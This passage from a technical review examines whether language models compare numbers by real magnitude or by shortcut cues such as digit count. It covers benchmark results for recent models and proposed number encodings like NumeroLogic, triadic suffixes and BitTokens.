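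### Criteria for calling something a shortcut

Four kinds of evidence support the claim that a model relies on a cue as a shortcut:

1. Its answers follow the cue on conflict pairs.
2. The cue predicts its errors better than the true margin does alone.
3. Changing the cue inside the model changes the answer.
4. Its accuracy falls in formats where the cue fails.

Each method has a weakness that the others can help cover. A model's answers on conflict pairs may fit several rules. For example, choosing 9.11 over 9.8 fits both the longer-is-larger rule and whole-number reading. The set of pairs also needs to be balanced, because a model that always picks the second item will seem to follow any cue that tends to favour that position.

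Errors are most informative when they come from pairs whose margins are similar in size but where the cue favours the right answer in one pair and the wrong answer in the other. For example, the margin is −0.04 for 110 cm and 1.2 m, and 0.03 for 130 cm and 1.2 m. A model that compares values imprecisely should make errors on both kinds of pair about equally often. A model that favours the larger number will tend to fail on pairs like 110 cm and 1.2 m, while one that favours the larger unit will tend to fail on pairs like 130 cm and 1.2 m. Even then, the errors could be caused by an unmeasured cue that correlates with the measured one.

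Changing a model's internal representations can show that its answer depends on the changed information, but only if the experimenter knows what that information is. Digit count is hard to isolate in this way because it is closely tied to magnitude. The clearest successes so far concern values, such as the birth years in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*. To make a similar case for digit count, a researcher would have to change a number's represented length without changing its represented value.

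A drop in accuracy from whole numbers to decimals could mean that a model relies on digit count or that it has seen fewer decimals. Pairs of decimals of equal length are a useful control. If the model does well on those and on pairs where the longer decimal is larger, but badly on pairs where the longer decimal is smaller, unfamiliarity with decimals can't explain the errors.

Showing that a model genuinely compares values requires the opposite results. The model should answer conflict pairs correctly, its errors should depend only on how close the values are, and rewriting a number without changing its value should not affect the answer. Changing the value inside the model should change the answer, while changing only the cue should not. In the units study, digit count fails the second criterion. The first and third remain untested there because the study had no conflict pairs for length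 and did not change digit count inside the model.

### When a cue is a heuristic

Sasaki and colleagues give a formal definition that depends on the task and not on the model. Let g be the correct comparison rule and f a rule based on a single cue. The rule f is a heuristic if there is at least one pair (q₁, q₂) in the task for which

f(q₁, q₂) ≠ g(q₁, q₂).

By this definition, picking the longer number is a heuristic for decimals but not for positive whole numbers of different lengths, even if a model follows the same internal steps in both tasks.

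The definition is easy to meet, since one failure among millions of pairs is enough. It also doesn't measure how much a model relies on the rule. Digit count would still be a heuristic for decimals even if a model gave it so little weight that it never changed an answer. The definition identifies which rules could cause errors, and the four criteria test whether one of them does.

Cues that fail when tested separately can succeed together. Picking the quantity with the larger number is a heuristic, and so is picking the one with the larger unit. But adding the exact number difference to the exact unit difference gives the true margin, which is never wrong. So a model that combines partial cues doesn't necessarily have a faulty method. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model.

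### Whether genuine comparison is a set of partial cues

Some researchers would expect any system that compares numbers to combine partial cues. García-Orza and colleagues describe a model of human comparison in which people process a number's sign, length and individual digits in parallel and weight each to suit the task. *Testing a model of componential processing of multi-symbol numbers* (Huber, Bahnmueller and colleagues, 2015) applied this kind of model to measurement units.

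People take longer to compare 47 with 92 than 42 with 87, although both pairs differ by 45. The tens digits are enough to decide both comparisons, but in 47 and 92 the smaller number has the larger units digit. People slowed down by this irrelevant digit still know which number is larger, so the influence of a partial cue doesn't by itself show that a comparison isn't genuine.

The opposing position is that understanding requires something more unified. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reserve the term "principled understanding" for a model that has replaced memorised cases with a compact procedure covering them all. They cite the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 as an example of a reusable procedure. But that circuit also favoured later years when the task called for an earlier one, so a compact circuit can still apply the wrong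 rule.

The main example is a small model that learned to add numbers modulo 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13 (126 − 113). It first memorised its training examples and later developed a method that worked on nearly all the examples it had not seen. The method represents each number as a position on each of five circles and scores every possible answer on each circle. On any one circle, wrong answers can score almost as high as 13, but only 13 scores high on all five, so the model can identify it by combining the scores.

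Each circle is unreliable on its own, much like a heuristic in the units study, but together the circles form a general method for modular addition. This makes the contrast between partial cues and principled computation less sharp. Beckmann and Queloz expect language models to use both, with a general procedure for some inputs and simpler heuristics for others.

The more important question is whether the weights give the right order throughout the task. A model could compare three-digit numbers by multiplying the digits by 100, 10 and 1 and adding the results, which always gives the right order. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, it would still get many pairs right, but it would rank 499 above 500, because 3 × 4 + 2 × 9 + 9 = 39 and 3 × 5 = 15. Both methods are weighted sums of the same partial cues, so the weights alone determine whether the method is a genuine comparison.

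A correct method of comparing numbers also uses digit count, because the number of digits in a whole number determines the weight of each digit. A model is comparing values if it uses length to assign weights before the decimal point and ignores length after it, but it is using a shortcut if it scores a number higher for every extra digit, wherever that digit appears.

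## Number formats, training and the accuracy of current models

Frontier models now compare two random numbers almost perfectly, so Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) left that task out of *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*. They tested eight large models from 2025 on three other tasks: finding the largest or smallest number in a list, sorting a list, and choosing the interval that contains a given number. Six of the models could write out long reasoning before answering, and when they did, they scored at least 99% on every task.

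The questions were harder than most comparisons people ask about. Each list had two to five numbers, with sizes from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Numbers drawn evenly from that range would nearly all be very large, so Kreitner and colleagues drew the order of magnitude first. They then chose the list's spread, which ranged from about one ten-trillionth of its average to about 100 times its average. They also varied the number of significant digits, up to 15.

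When the spread is small, the numbers share their leading digits, as in 5000.4, 5000.13 and 5000.07. The largest is 5000.4, but the other two have more digits, so the longer-is-larger rule fails. Whole-number reading also fails, because it ranks 5000.13 above 5000.4. A model that followed either rule would get too many such lists wrong to score 99%.

Each task had 500 questions, so even a perfect score is consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.6%. Kreitner and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for lists where length conflicts with value. A model could still rely on length in rare cases without visibly affecting its score.

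### Accuracy without reasoning

The table shows the percentage of correct answers with reasoning switched off, or set to a minimum for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column gives the interval score with full reasoning.

| Model | Largest or smallest | Sorting | Interval | Interval, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
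| Qwen3 235B | 95.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 96.8 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 92.4 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 81.4 | 99.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4 | 95.6 | 76.0 | Not tested |

Most models needed no reasoning to find the largest number or sort a list, but some did much worse on intervals. Comparing the numbers probably wasn't the problem, since DeepSeek sorted 99.6% of its lists correctly and sorting requires the same kind of comparison. The answer to the interval task is a single letter, so a model without reasoning has to finish every comparison and match the result to a letter before it writes anything, whereas in sorting it can choose one number at a time.

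Tokenization might also matter. The three best interval scores belong to models that give each digit its own token, if Qwen3 counts as one. (Kreitner and colleagues place it with models that group digits, but *TokSuite* lists it as splitting every digit.) However, Qwen3 also had the lowest score for finding the largest or smallest number, so single-digit tokens don't explain the results across tasks.

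Full reasoning closed the gap but used far more tokens. GPT-5 averaged 514 tokens per interval question with full reasoning and 15 with minimal reasoning. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators or code, but they could not check what the proprietary models did internally.

### Long numbers, long lists and mixed notation

In August 2026, Ni published results for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on the *Number Cookbook* tasks, which include comparison, arithmetic and digit tasks. All three models did worse on longer numbers. With minimal reasoning, Gemini 3 scored 92.5% on the shorter inputs and 63.4% on the longer ones. With high reasoning, it scored 86.4% and 85.0%, but used about 21 times as many tokens.

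These scores require an exact match, so a model that picks the right number but miscopies it gets no credit. That happened often in older models. When Yang and colleagues asked for the larger of two decimals with 61 to 100 digits, the answers were typically 30 to 60 digits too long or too short. Claude's advantage on long decimals, which Ni attributes to its tokenizer, could therefore come from better copying. Labelling the numbers A and B and asking for the letter would test comparison without requiring the model to copy a long number.

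Ni also gave the models questions about lists of 100 numbers. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, Gemini 3 between 66% and 69%, and Claude Opus 4.6 33.9%. Some of these low scores may reflect problems with prompts or marking. In the same study, Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored 26.4% on variations of grade-school word problems, although Ni notes that frontier models exceed 95% on the original problems.

The way answers are marked can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five open-weight systems word problems with the same quantities written in different ways. When the quantities were in scientific notation, the marking program accepted between 0.5% and 35% of the answers, because it could read 1.494e4 but not the usual form, 1.494 × 10⁴. After Atta-Duncan corrected for this, accuracy was between 89% and 99.6%, and many of the remaining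 failures were answers that had hit the length limit.

Other errors were real, such as those of Mistral Small 4, which answered only 69.9% of the problems correctly when the quantities were in a smaller unit than the answer. In one problem, a carpenter cut 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, and the model gave the total as 3630 metres instead of 36.3. Of its 301 wrong answers to these problems, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. If the model then had to check the total against a limit of 40 metres, it could compare 3630 with 40 correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

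The evidence on direct comparisons in mixed notation is older. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, GPT-4.1 scored 94%. It made errors even when the values were far apart, though it made more when they were close. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and newer models may do better.

Models also do worse at arithmetic when numbers appear in less common scripts or formats. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, found that accuracy on the same problems dropped substantially. Giving the models worked examples or a key to the numerals restored much of the lost accuracy.

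### Ways of changing what the model receives

Several researchers have proposed giving models more information about a number than its digits. The table shows what each method supplies for three numbers, starting from a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits.

| Method | 9.8 | 9.11 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | `9` `.` `8` | `9` `.` `1` `1` | `1` `0` `0` `0` |
| Digit count first | `1.1:9.8` | `1.2:9.11` | `4:1000` |
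| Triadic suffixes | `9` `.` `800p` | `9` `.` `110p` | `1k` `000` |
| Value-aware embedding | Value vector, then digits | Value vector, then digits | Value vector, then digits |
| BitTokens | One vector of bits | One vector of bits | One vector of bits |

#### Digit count first

*NumeroLogic* (Schwartz, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) proposed writing the digit count before each number, so that 42 becomes 2:42. A model that reads from left to right can then use the count to identify the first digit's place value as soon as it reaches that digit. When the model writes a number, it has to generate the digit count first. A simple program adds the counts to the input and removes them from the output, using special tokens instead of the colon.

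*NumeroLogic* puts a digit count before each number, which simplifies the first step in comparing whole numbers, checking whether one has more digits. Comparing 3:995 with 4:1000 only requires comparing 3 with 4. For decimals, the prefix gives the number of digits on each side of the point. It is 1.1 for 9.8 and 1.2 for 9.11, so a model that compared the prefixes would wrongly choose 9.11 as the larger number. Giving only the number of digits before the point would avoid this error.

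Schwartz and colleagues reported gains on arithmetic and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but neither result shows whether the format improves comparison. Dutulescu and colleagues later tested a version in which the model predicts the digit count of its answer. That model picked the larger number 99.1% of the time, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary model. But this may not have been a fair test of the format, since the model scored 17.5% when asked for the length of a number, while the ordinary model scored 100%.

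The main drawback is longer input. With one token per digit and three special tokens around the prefix and number, 9.8 takes nine tokens instead of three.

#### Triadic suffixes

*A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (Chetverina, 2026) proposes grouping digits in threes and labeling each group with its size. Whole numbers use suffixes such as k for thousands and m for millions. After the decimal point, the scheme pads each group to three digits with zeros and adds one or more p's to show how far the group is from the decimal point. The decimal parts of 9.8 and 9.11 become 800p and 110p, so even a model that compared only the last tokens would correctly choose 9.8 as the larger number.

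Padding removes differences in length only within a group. The numbers 9.112 and 9.1115 become `9` `.` `112p` and `9` `.` `111p` `500pp`. The longer number is smaller, but comparing the last tokens would make it seem larger because 500 is larger than 112. The model still has to compare the first groups after the point before any later ones.

Chetverina has not trained a model with this scheme, so there are no results on any task, including comparison. One version adds 10 tokens to the vocabulary, and another adds up to 10,000 tokens that each combine digits with a suffix. In both versions, the model has to learn embeddings for the new tokens. The padding also erases the difference between 9.8 and 9.80, which matters when trailing zeros record the precision of a measurement. An optional extra token could preserve this difference.

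#### Value-aware embeddings

Dutulescu and colleagues keep the ordinary digits but put an extra token before each number. A small network computes that token's embedding from the number's sign, the digits on each side of the decimal point, the digit count and the number of decimal places. The method therefore adds information about value without removing length as a possible cue.

One study trained GPT-2 models from scratch on about 22 million questions with numbers of up to seven digits, comparing an ordinary model with two versions that used an extra token. Across all tasks, the better version raised accuracy from 68.7% to 72.4%. On picking the larger number, the two versions scored 99.4% and 99.6%, against 99.4% for the ordinary model. That left almost no room for improvement, so the test can't show whether the extra token would help a model that makes more comparison errors.

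Training takes twice as much computation because the model has to learn both to predict the value embedding and to use it. Dutulescu and colleagues haven't tested the method on a large pretrained model.

#### BitTokens

Kreitner and colleagues go furthest. Their BitTokens method replaces the whole written number with a single token that carries its 64-bit floating-point form, the format in which computers usually store decimals. That form has one bit for the sign s, 11 for the exponent E and 52 for the fraction f:

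value = (−1)ˢ × (1 + f) × 2^(E − 1023)

The two numbers in the well-known question become:

- **9.8** = 1.225 × 2³, with fraction bits starting 00111
- **9.11** = 1.13875 × 2³, with fraction bits starting 00100

In binary floating point, 9.8 and 9.11 have the same exponent, and their fractions first differ at the fourth bit, where 9.8 has a 1 and 9.11 has a 0. The number of decimal places doesn't affect the comparison, and 9.8 and 9.80 have the same encoding. The exponent works like a digit count in base 2, but it depends on the number's size and not on how someone wrote it. Of two positive numbers, the one with the larger exponent is always larger.

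To compare encodings, Kreitner and colleagues trained models with 117 million parameters on text, three comparison tasks and three arithmetic tasks at once. They included xVal and FoNE, two earlier methods that also use one token per number. xVal scales a single vector by the number's value, and FoNE represents digits as positions on circles. The table shows accuracy and the average number of tokens in a question and answer about the largest or smallest number.

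| Encoding | Largest or smallest | Sorting | Interval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | 99.1% | 95.5% | 99.2% | 76.5 |
| Up to three digits per token | 99.1% | 92.7% | 99.3% | 42.6 |
| xVal | 0.1% | 0.0% | 32.4% | 13.1 |
| FoNE | 85.9% | 57.4% | 99.7% | 13.1 |
| BitTokens | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 13.1 |

BitTokens did best, but ordinary digits did nearly as well. When Kreitner and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, models with single-digit tokens and models with BitTokens both scored at least 99.8% on all three comparison tasks. A small model can therefore learn to compare written decimals almost perfectly. On comparison tasks, BitTokens help mostly by using fewer tokens and leaving more of the model's capacity for other tasks.

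FoNE's scores also show why a method should be tested with more than one kind of answer. It was almost perfect on intervals, where the answer is a letter, but poor at sorting, where the model has to write the numbers out. It may therefore have trouble producing numbers rather than comparing them. Similarly, Baeumel and colleagues trained small models on three-digit addition, varying the tokens for the question and the answer separately, and found that the choice of tokens mattered mainly in the answer.

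BitTokens require both a program that finds numbers in text and an extra output layer that turns bits back into numbers. Kreitner and colleagues have tested them only in small models trained from scratch. Their program doesn't read scientific notation as a single value, so 5.7 × 10² would still need several steps. BitTokens could also cause errors with software versions, since 9.1 and 9.10 are different releases but would have the same encoding.

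### Conflict pairs in training data

A simpler approach is to keep the format and change the training examples. If the longer number is larger in every training pair, the longer-is-larger rule makes no errors, so training does not penalize it. If a share c of the unequal-length pairs are conflict pairs, in which the longer number is smaller, the rule's accuracy on unequal-length pairs is 1 − c. At c = 0.5, it does no better than guessing.

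Adding too many conflict pairs would create the opposite problem, because at c = 1 a model could get every pair right by choosing the shorter number. The training set would also need equal-length pairs with close values, and pairs such as 9.8 and 9.07, where whole-number reading and the longer-is-larger rule disagree. Comparing the digits would then be the only rule that always works.

Two results suggest that ordinary training on such pairs can work. The ordinary GPT-2 model that scored 99.4% in Dutulescu and colleagues' test had trained on the *Number Cookbook* data, whose sample questions include the pair 1.114 and 1.12, in which the shorter number is larger. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, fine-tuning on mixed-notation pairs corrected most of the models' errors. Many of those pairs were probably conflict pairs, because the number in scientific notation usually has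 more digits, whether or not it is the larger one.

Neither study trained one model with conflict pairs and another without them, so the gains could have come from general practice at comparing numbers. A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of the same model on equally large training sets that differ only in the share of conflict pairs. The test questions should include lengths and notations missing from the training data, since Ni concludes from a review of earlier work that this kind of fine-tuning carries over poorly to new formats.

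Training data is also easier to change than the number format once a model has been trained. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning improved Llama 3.1 8B on many number tasks. They also tried fine-tuning with changes to the tokenizer, the number format or the way the model encodes token positions, but none of these versions beat ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that such changes conflict with what the model has already learned.
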